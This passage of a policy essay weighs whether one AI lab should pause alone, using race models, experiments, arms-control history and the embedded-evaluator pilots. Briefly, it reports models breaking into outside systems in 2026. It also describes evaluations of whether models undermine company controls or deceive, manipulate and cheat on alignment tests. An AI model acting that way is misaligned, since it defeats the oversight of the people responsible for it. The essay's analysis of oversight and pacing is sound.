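When pacing works in this model, the leader holds at the safety level while its rival catches up at full speed, and then they advance together. A firm that is tied with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing, because the danger depends only on whoever is ahead. A firm's restraint therefore helps most when that firm is ahead, but it uses up the lead. A lab that hopes to save its lead for later safety work will find this hard to accept.

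Pacing also has to start early enough. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and would also be dangerous. People who think AI is already at that point are often the strongest supporters of a pause, but if they are right, profit-seeking firms in this model would be the hardest to persuade to pause without outside help.

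Anything that makes safety advance faster makes pacing easier. In the example, if safety advances at four-fifths of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. At a constant hazard of 0.9, where the two firms could have either raced or paced before, there is then no equilibrium in which both always race. Patient firms also pace more readily when the danger grows as they go further, because they give more weight to later dangers.

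Pacing is harder when progress is hidden. Labs use their newest models internally before anyone outside sees them, so Fudenberg and Koh added a delay to their model between building a capability and revealing it. In the middle case, pacing can then last only if the delay is short enough. If safety advances at half speed and the delay is six months, a firm that cheats can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. The rival can then race, but it may never catch up. Evaluators embedded in labs would shorten the delay, which gives labs a selfish reason to accept them.

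Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but their result concerns a different kind of information. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions, while one that learns a rival has slowed down has a reason to slow down too. Embedded evaluators could reveal both kinds of information, so it would be sensible for them to confirm that a lab is keeping to an agreed pace without disclosing how near it is to a breakthrough.

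*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model, in which firms that stop can never restart. If the danger is high and each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If that news arrives more slowly, each firm would rather confirm that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. The paper then adds the possibility that each firm suspects its rival might be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster is certain. If trust is middling, they may stop immediately or never. If trust is high, two sensible firms will probably not race forever.

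In this version, slightly faster detection can keep firms from holding back early when trust is moderate, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to go first. Stopping first becomes safe only when detection is fast enough. Labs that each promise to pause once the others have could get stuck in the same way, which is a point in favour of Irving's plan to pause first.

Both models assume two firms that care only about profits. Real executives presumably also want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, and Fudenberg and Koh note that counting such losses makes pacing easier to sustain. Pacing would probably be harder to sustain with more firms, because each would have more rivals to watch.

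### A prize for speed and a shared danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about what firms can do without a rule. The paper covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical labs each choose how much of their computing power (compute) to use for making models more capable. Each lab also uses 5% of its compute for safety, and whatever remains serves customers.

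The labs hurry for two reasons. First, they are competing for commercial leadership, and each month of head start improves a lab's odds. A lab that is one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level. Second, a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have built, but each lab counts only its own third of the loss and so ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates.

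Gan then asks how much a month's delay must reduce the total danger over the whole period before a lab will accept it. If one rule sets the same pace for everyone, a reduction of 0.25% is enough to make up for the lost time. A racing lab needs a reduction of about 8.3%: 0.25% for the lost time, 0.5% because it ignores its rivals' losses, and 7.5% because of the contest.

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
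|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Even with a research share of 0.06%, the labs in the model still do a lot of research after 69 months, because compute doubles every six months. By then they have almost 2,900 times as much compute as they started with, so 0.06% of it is more than their entire starting amount.

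The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. The model therefore does not show that labs will race at that speed. It implies that if they do, most of the pressure must come from the prize, because neither impatience nor indifference to other labs' losses is enough to explain that speed.

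The share of the extra danger attributed to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If each lab is first made to count all the danger from its own research, removing the contest closes 39% of that gap. The average is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the benefit of a common rule falls from 69 percentage points to 21.

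In Gan's main calculation, adding labs makes each one race harder, because each has another rival to beat and a smaller share of the danger to worry about. This counts against founding a careful lab to compete with careless ones. But the calculation assumes that, at any given pace, the industry's total danger is the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds its own danger, a newcomer doesn't necessarily make the others hurry, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

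Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings at once. No lab could get ahead, so there would be no reward for speed. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so each would have to take into account all the danger it added. The labs would voluntarily slow to the same pace as under a common rule.

This result is surprising because people usually expect publishing to speed up a technology. It depends on complete and immediate publication, since labs that published late or withheld some work would regain a reason to hurry. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out. Publishing everything would be dangerous advice for a single lab, because doing so alone would help its rivals without removing their reason to race.

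In the model, the White House accord from September does not slow the race, because its audits leave each lab free to choose its own speed. Audits could still make labs devote more compute to safety. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the labs did not also raise capability research from 50% to 75% of compute. With the same safety share and a common rule, the risk would be about 4%. Gan does not model how well the audits would work, so these figures estimate what more safety compute could do, not what the accord would do.

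### One lab slows down

Gan's most direct test of unilateral restraint holds one lab to a lower research share and lets the other two choose theirs.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if only this lab slows | Risk if all labs do the same | Part of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

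When one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35% of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls by about 18 percentage points, compared with 69 points under a common rule. Gan concludes that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule. That is true, but by Gan's figures one lab out of three still achieves 27% of what all three could achieve together, and few advocates of stopping alone would claim more.

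Most of the improvement comes directly from the one lab's restraint. Gan's figures imply that if the other two labs had carried on as before, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, because one of the three sources of danger had nearly gone. The rivals' slowdown accounts for only the last four percentage points. It also gains little time, since at 35% of compute they finish the takeoff period after about 20 months instead of 18.

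When one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Each rival becomes more likely to win the prize, which makes extra speed less valuable to a lab that was already likely to win but may make it more valuable to a lab with poor odds. With three labs, slight restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses, and speed up if it is worth less than that. In Gan's main case the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so very slight restraint produces almost no response. With four labs, the prize would have to be worth more than eight times that amount for rivals to slow down.

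Gan finds that even if all three labs pledged to keep to the slow pace, each would gain by breaking the pledge. The labs are in something close to a prisoner's dilemma, where a lab that holds back makes the world safer but gives up its chance of winning. A company that answers only to its investors will not hold back, but one that says it exists to reduce the danger has to explain why it would not.

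### How the models treat the four premises

These two lines of work reach very different conclusions about the continuation premise, probably largely because they differ in how freely firms can respond to each other. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff period, so none can threaten to speed up if another breaks a pledge. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can speed up at any moment, and that threat can hold both of them to a safe pace. Real labs are somewhere in between, since they can change their plans from month to month, but a training run takes time and rivals may not learn about it until it is over.

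Gan's results largely support the replacement premise, since the rivals arrive only two months late. The risk falls anyway because Gan assumes that any lab can cause a catastrophe, including one that finishes behind the others. Fewer labs running dangerous systems then means less danger, even if powerful AI arrives at almost the same time. If only the first system matters, as Armstrong and colleagues assume, this benefit disappears. What is left is the short delay and any change in who wins. (A lead changes the picture. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper about two countries, the leading one can cut the risk from 80% to 29% by pausing alone for 12 months.)

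How a person expects AI to go wrong should therefore affect whether they think one firm should stop alone. Fear of accidents and escapes at every lab is a good reason to want fewer labs, but someone who thinks the first superintelligence will settle everything has to care more about who builds it. In 2026, models from several companies broke into outside systems. These incidents look more like the danger Gan describes, though they don't show how a much larger catastrophe would begin.

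None of these models tests the comparison premise, because Gan's labs are identical and Fudenberg and Koh's firms differ only in any head start. A careful lab would remove less danger by stopping than a typical one would. Suppose one of the three labs in Gan's example contributed half as much danger as each of its two rivals, with the total unchanged. If that lab nearly stopped and its rivals carried on as before, the risk would fall from 75% to about 67%, compared with 61% when the labs are identical. The risk would still fall, as in the earlier example of four labs, unless a worse lab took the careful lab's place or its rivals became less careful.

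Both sets of results also assume that much of the influence premise is false. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. In Gan's model, a month of safety research is equally productive whether models are weak or strong. If researchers could learn only from the newest models, a slower race would give them less to work with. Gan finds that if safety research yielded no knowledge, even a common rule would not slow the labs, and slowing down would make matters worse because the world would be exposed to dangerous systems for longer.

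A lab that believes strongly in the influence premise can therefore reject these arguments for restraint without contradicting itself, but it should then also doubt that a coordinated slowdown would help. Amodei does not doubt this, because he assumes in arguing for pacing that safety research can make good progress while capabilities advance more slowly. If so, the time one lab would gain for the world by stopping would also be useful, and his objection to stopping alone has to rest on how little time that would be and who would be ahead afterward.

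## What rivals have done when one party held back

Past behaviour can narrow the disagreement between these models a little. When one company holds back, a rival might copy a safety practice, such as a test, a written policy or an outside check, or it might copy the slowdown by taking longer to build something or not building it. Only a copied slowdown counts against the continuation premise, because a company can adopt safety practices and still race as fast as before.

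### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each person played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each earned 1 unit for the round if both played safe and 2 if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

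Unsafe moves raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything. That chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had always played unsafe, and half as much for one who had played unsafe half the time. The table shows average earnings for a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Each earns if both always play safe | Each earns if both always play unsafe | How often players chose unsafe |
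|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

In the two riskier groups, a pair would have done far better by staying safe throughout, yet players chose unsafe more than half the time. The rules made an unsafe move tempting, because just one won the whole prize against someone who played safe in all nine rounds. Where the maximum setback risk was 60%, a single unsafe move carried a risk of less than 7% and earned about 103 units on average, compared with 59 for playing safe in every round.

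A rival's last move predicted a player's choice better than the size of the risk did. In the main analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. Players made unsafe choices 58% of the time overall, so the higher ratio would mean about 46% unsafe choices after a safe move and 67% after an unsafe one (a rough calculation from the regression results). Players responded to restraint, but by this estimate they still answered a safe move with an unsafe one nearly half the time.

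Even that may overstate the response. Some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout, which would make the two players' choices look connected. When the researchers allowed for this, an unsafe move by one player raised the odds of an unsafe move by the other by only about a third, and the result just missed statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind makes players take more risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, being ahead was associated with slightly more risk-taking.

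Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance. They had predicted that players would choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a separate test of each person's appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The game also leaves out much of what matters in AI. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, nobody could leave the race or announce a pause, and the prize was worth about as much as a coffee. The results are reasonable evidence that some people hold back when a rival does, but they are a poor guide to how many AI companies would.

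The researchers also simulated a population of players who copied successful strategies. With a maximum risk of 60%, the most successful strategy was to open with an unsafe move and then repeat the rival's last move. Two players using this strategy stay unsafe for the whole race, even though each would switch to safe as soon as the other did.

### Weapons programmes

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years and kept only defensive research. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972, but secretly expanded its own programme. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, and the programme as a whole came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped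 from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

The Soviet case supports the continuation premise better than any other here. The Soviet Union kept its programme going for two decades, signed a treaty and lied about complying with it. But Soviet officials may not have known that the United States had held back. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed the Americans had only hidden their work better. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later reported that US intelligence had used double agents to persuade Moscow that a secret American programme continued. If so, the Soviet Union was racing partly against an American programme that did not exist.

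Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons looks sound even though the Soviet Union kept developing them. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, his advisers saw little military use for biological ones, and nothing suggests that an American programme would have made the Soviet one smaller. The fact that a rival will continue is therefore not enough to justify continuing. The race argument holds only if the work is also worth something to the side that would give it up.

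Nuclear tests were easier to observe, since each side could detect the other's larger explosions from a distance. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a long series of tests, announced that it would stop and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. They went ahead with their planned summer tests, and the Soviet Union started again in September. By then President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year from the opening of talks on 31 October, as long as the Soviet Union held back too. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November, but Eisenhower kept to his offer, and none of the three countries tested again for almost three years.

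France, which had not promised to stop nuclear testing, tested its first bomb in 1960. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It set off more than 50 nuclear explosions in about two months, including the largest in history. The United States began testing underground within two weeks of the first Soviet explosion.

So a rival did copy a slowdown here, although the Soviet request succeeded only after the Americans had finished their own series. Public fear of radioactive fallout was pushing all three governments to stop testing, and each had plenty of results to study. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium with a series too large to improvise, so it must have been preparing while it held back. A lab could likewise spend a pause in AI development designing its next training run. Outsiders would also find it harder to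 notice a training run than a nuclear explosion.

The quickest response came in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap all its short-range nuclear weapons launched from the ground and remove those carried on its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to match him but did not wait for a treaty. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts. By May 1992 the other former Soviet republics had sent their short-range warheads to Russia.

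Unlike most AI developers, though, both governments already wanted to get rid of the weapons they gave up. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance that these weapons were meant to fight or defend, had dissolved that summer. A failed coup in August had also made both leaders afraid of losing track of warheads. Bush's announcement gave Gorbachev a reason to quickly make cuts that already suited him. The two sides never set up inspections, and American officials later said that Russia had not completed all the cuts it promised. The case shows that one side can start a mutual reduction alone when the other no longer wants to race, as in an assurance game, but it is weak evidence of how a rival that still expects to win would respond.

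### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals into a common gut bacterium. Colleagues warned him that the bacterium might spread, and in 1971 he unilaterally postponed that step. Other researchers kept working on the technique. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer led the first experiments in which bacteria copied DNA that scientists had cut and rejoined, although these experiments did not use a tumour virus.

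The better-known pause began in July 1974, when Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. The signatories included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure. Almost all scientists seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to its risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines the next year.

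The field carried on when Berg paused alone and quietly, but it stopped when he and the other leading competitors publicly asked for a pause that covered a short list of experiments and would end with a meeting. It also helped that the field was small, that its members needed grants and the good opinion of their colleagues, and that few of them had commercial investors to satisfy. Breaking the pause would have hurt a young scientist's reputation more than it helped.

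The pause also did not extend to the people it might have been most important to stop. In the same years, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, partly to apply the new genetics to weapons.

### Models that companies withheld

AI companies have no record of mutual pauses like these. When one has held back, it has usually withheld a finished model from the public.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, and said it would not release the full version for fear that people would use it for spam and false news. It released the smallest of four versions that month, two larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then others had built comparable models. In August two young researchers from Brown University released their own copy, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing. The same month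 Nvidia described a similar model more than five times as large, and in September Salesforce released one slightly bigger than GPT-2. One student, Connor Leahy, tried to rebuild the model but decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI.

OpenAI had published a paper explaining how GPT-2 worked, which made it easier to copy. Several groups were already building larger language models, so many of these releases would probably have come anyway. The episode supports the replacement premise, since others produced equivalents in about six months. It is much weaker evidence on whether rivals would slow down if OpenAI did, because OpenAI never slowed down. OpenAI was building GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large, and described it the following May.

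Anthropic's decision to keep the first Claude for research in 2022 is a purer case of giving up an advantage, and Anthropic lost more by it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and quickly became the best-known AI company in the world. Anthropic did not release Claude widely until March 2023. But Anthropic had not announced that it was holding a chatbot back, so its rivals could not follow its example. They may even have assumed that a competitor was about to release one. Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* in February 2023 that some OpenAI executives had wanted to release a chatbot quickly because they feared a competitor would do so first.

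Other companies were also holding models back that autumn. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August but did not release it until the following March. Google had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but had not opened it to the general public, partly because it worried about errors and its reputation. Within ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google announced a public chatbot built on LaMDA. Several companies had briefly held back, each for its own reasons, and this ended as soon as one of them released a chatbot. That pattern fits an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma, at least for Google. In an assurance game, a company that holds back in silence gets none of the benefit, because its rivals still expect it to race.

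Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview much more publicly in April 2026. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic gave it only to a group of partners who would use it to repair software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic also published a 244-page document on what the model could do, its first such document for a model it was not selling.

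Google responded by joining the partners. WaveSpeed's *what is claude mythos preview* lists Google alongside Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, and quotes Anthropic as saying it hoped eventually to let customers use models of this class at scale. Joining gave Google a chance to fix its own software with a competitor's best model. Google could cooperate on defence without holding back a model of its own.

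OpenAI had a rival product ready in under three months. *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (Deutscher, 2026) covered the launch on 26 June. OpenAI at first restricted the model to customers whom the Trump administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that it did so because the administration asked. This suggests that OpenAI was not imitating Anthropic. The company said such a process should not become the normal way to release models, and it expected to make the model more widely available within weeks.

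Anthropic may have influenced OpenAI's release through the government instead. O'Brien writes that officials had grown more concerned since Anthropic warned them about Mythos, and that some of Trump's allies blamed the company for the extra scrutiny. If they were right, Anthropic's warning led to a limit on OpenAI that OpenAI did not want. Two weeks earlier, the same officials had treated Anthropic more harshly, forcing it to take its two newest models offline by barring foreign nationals from using them.

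Anthropic also held back only briefly, for nine weeks, and kept developing during that time. On 9 June, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announced that a model of the same class was available for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI therefore had no slowdown to copy, and its quick arrival is again evidence about replacement.

In October, the Chinese company Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material about cyberattacks from the data before training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot then published the model's weights on 4 November. Once weights are public, nobody can take them back or reliably stop users from removing safeguards, so a company that wants to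 release them has good reason to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Moonshot may also have wanted to avoid trouble with governments after a year of alarm about AI hacking.

The previous version had scored 33%, so the new one was still far more capable of hacking. The sacrifice did not hurt Moonshot's standing. Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the models with public weights on a general index of progress. Moonshot gave up some capability but did not slow down. Its rivals have had only six weeks to respond, and they could copy the filtering only in models they have yet to train. The case bears more on the comparison premise, because a Chinese competitor accepted a weaker product for safety even though its American rivals could not have forced it to.

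### Safety practices that spread

Written safety frameworks have spread further than any other practice that one lab began. GovAI counts 11 companies that have adopted one since Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and notes that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Companies wrote these frameworks partly to imitate Anthropic and partly because governments pressed for them. The British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments to write frameworks setting out when a risk would be too high to accept. Some of the 11 companies had therefore already promised to write one. Anthropic's example probably affected what the frameworks looked like more than whether companies wrote them.

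The exceptions in Anthropic's policy may have spread too. According to GovAI, the first version let the company loosen its own restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, published in October 2024, extended this to any case in which another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Within six months, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published frameworks that also took careless competitors into account. Both had their own reasons to want such a clause, so they may not have taken it from Anthropic.

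No lab has publicly said that its framework made it stop training, so the spread of frameworks doesn't show whether rivals would copy an actual delay.

Embedding evaluators is the most recent practice to spread, and the timing is clearer. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that on 12 September Altman responded to Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators employee-like access by promising the same at OpenAI. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

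Anthropic acted first, on its own pledge. On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the company and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses use AI, so whether it meets the letter's condition depends on how much of that work involves Anthropic. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its assessments.

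OpenAI published its version on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers four organisations. Two of them set out their terms in more detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Organisation | Scale of the pilot | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine the company's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice |
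| METR | One large training run at first | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed |
| Transluce | Staff on site for six weeks | How well OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | Researchers using their company's own tools | What happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's staff make them safer |

Evaluators see only what each task requires, which is less than an employee can see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, let OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently,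 though it may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and thinks the four organisations are good choices, but says the pilot does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

Google has tried a different kind of outside check. In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) described tests in a secure computing environment where evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see their questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that one of the evaluators, AVERI, gave Google a confidential report and that no safety score came out. Such tests protect both sides' secrets, but they examine a model from outside and cannot show how the company trains it or how fast. Google's tests also came before Anthropic's pledge, so they were not a response to it. Neither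 Google nor Musk's xAI appears to have announced embedded evaluators since the pledge.

Altman's pledge, made in public within days of Anthropic's, looks like a direct copy of it, but the pilot has other likely causes. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting commitments that all the signatories of the White House accord made together. The labs also had some experience of sharing access, since METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI half a year before the pledge. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks companies that sign it to have independent outsiders assess their models in most cases, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The break-in at Hugging Face had also exposed a gap in the usual method of testing finished models. Apollo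 Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

OpenAI's pilot had many causes, and Anthropic probably made it happen sooner or made it larger. That gives some support to the idea of a race to the top. But OpenAI's version was weaker than Anthropic's, as one would expect when a company wants credit for a practice while giving up less for it, and it left OpenAI free to choose its own pace.

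### Has any lab stopped training by itself?

OpenAI paused briefly after the Hugging Face breach, but it had a fault to repair and did not ask anyone to join it. A competitor could reasonably see that pause as OpenAI's own problem, and no other lab is known to have stopped in response. Anthropic has voluntarily delayed its next pretraining run, but much other work continues, and rivals have had only days to react.

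No frontier lab appears to have voluntarily and publicly halted its frontier training, then waited long enough to see what the others would do. In September, when several chief executives were calling for a slower pace, The Times of India's *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) observed that all of them were still building. The White House science adviser had told the labs they were free to stop if they thought their products were dangerous.

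Nobody has therefore observed what the continuation premise describes, which is rivals carrying on after one developer stops. Developers often point out, correctly, that their rivals are racing, but those rivals have only ever raced against competitors who were racing too. They would behave this way in a prisoner's dilemma, but also in an assurance game where nobody has yet been the first to hold back. The claim that rivals would carry on is a forecast. It may be correct, and the speed with which others matched GPT-2 and Mythos shows that a lab that stopped could lose its place within months if its rivals did carry on.

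Supporters of stopping alone have no direct evidence either. They can point to Gorbachev's reply in 1991 and to the biologists of 1974, but those rivals had less to gain from racing than an AI company does today. No one has tested Gan's prediction that two labs would slow down a little if a third nearly stopped.

The older cases offer some guidance on how a pause would go. The biologists and Gorbachev responded to specific public requests, and they had their own reasons to agree. Soviet weapons scientists did not believe that the other side had stopped, and in 2022 OpenAI could not have known that Anthropic was holding back. A lab that paused quietly, or that could not prove it had paused, would probably see its rivals continue. It would learn little from this about how they would respond to a pause they could see.

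## The argument between the United States and China

The national version of the race argument holds that if American firms slow down, China will take the lead, and that this would be worse than the dangers of going fast. A lab that paused publicly might persuade other American labs to follow, and Congress could require them to, but neither would bind a Chinese company. Unlike the argument about rival firms, the national version therefore counts against a common rule for the whole American industry as much as against one lab pausing alone.

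President Trump used this argument within days of Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes him as saying that the United States was ahead of China, that "frankly, I want to keep it that way", and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Vice President Vance and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, have gone further. Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI, and Hegseth has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote both men in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* and disagree with them.

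Amodei shares the fear, and wrote in the essay Trump was answering that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He and Trump disagree mainly about whether the United States can slow down and still stay ahead.

### From a lead to lasting dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for racing China in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, so that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes this passage and then disputes it. Aschenbrenner has to explain how a lead of a few months could become permanent, because in most industries such a lead matters little.

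The usual explanation is automated research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American AI takes over AI research six months before Chinese AI does, and that progress then speeds up tenfold. In those six months the United States makes five years' worth of ordinary progress. China then speeds up too and stays six months behind, but that gap now equals five years of progress at the old rate. If the American systems can design weapons or cyberattacks that disable China's forces, including its nuclear missiles, the United States could act before China catches up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for "complete world domination". The same reasoning applies if China leads, which is why Aschenbrenner thinks the United States must not come second. He also thinks a comfortable lead would leave time for safety work at the end, much as in Plan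 C.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead would last, because knowledge about AI leaks. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. But the release showed that the approach was effective, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson also expect self-improvement to run into limits on chips and electricity. They wrote that in May, before the acceleration that Amodei reports. The acceleration weakens their doubt about self-improvement, but it doesn't show that progress will keep compounding.

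Their point about nuclear weapons is harder to answer. Many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, so hackers could not easily disable them. They add that a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, writes that most advocates of racing do not say what the winner should do after getting there first. He also notes that the United States failed to impose its will in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being far stronger. Disarming a country from a distance might be easier than governing it, but it would still mean attacking a nuclear power that had not attacked first.

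Some officials who talk about the race don't expect artificial general intelligence soon. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the idea that it is imminent "a distraction". David Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". China is already doing well by that measure. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) points out that users downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model with public weights, three billion times in six months.

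Losing customers to Qwen would hurt the United States, but governments weigh commercial losses like that against safety whenever they regulate medicines or cars. An official who thinks superintelligence is far away cannot also argue that the country's survival depends on reaching it first.

### Whether China would carry on

China would almost certainly keep developing AI if American firms slowed down. It is less clear that China would try to build superintelligence regardless of what the United States did.

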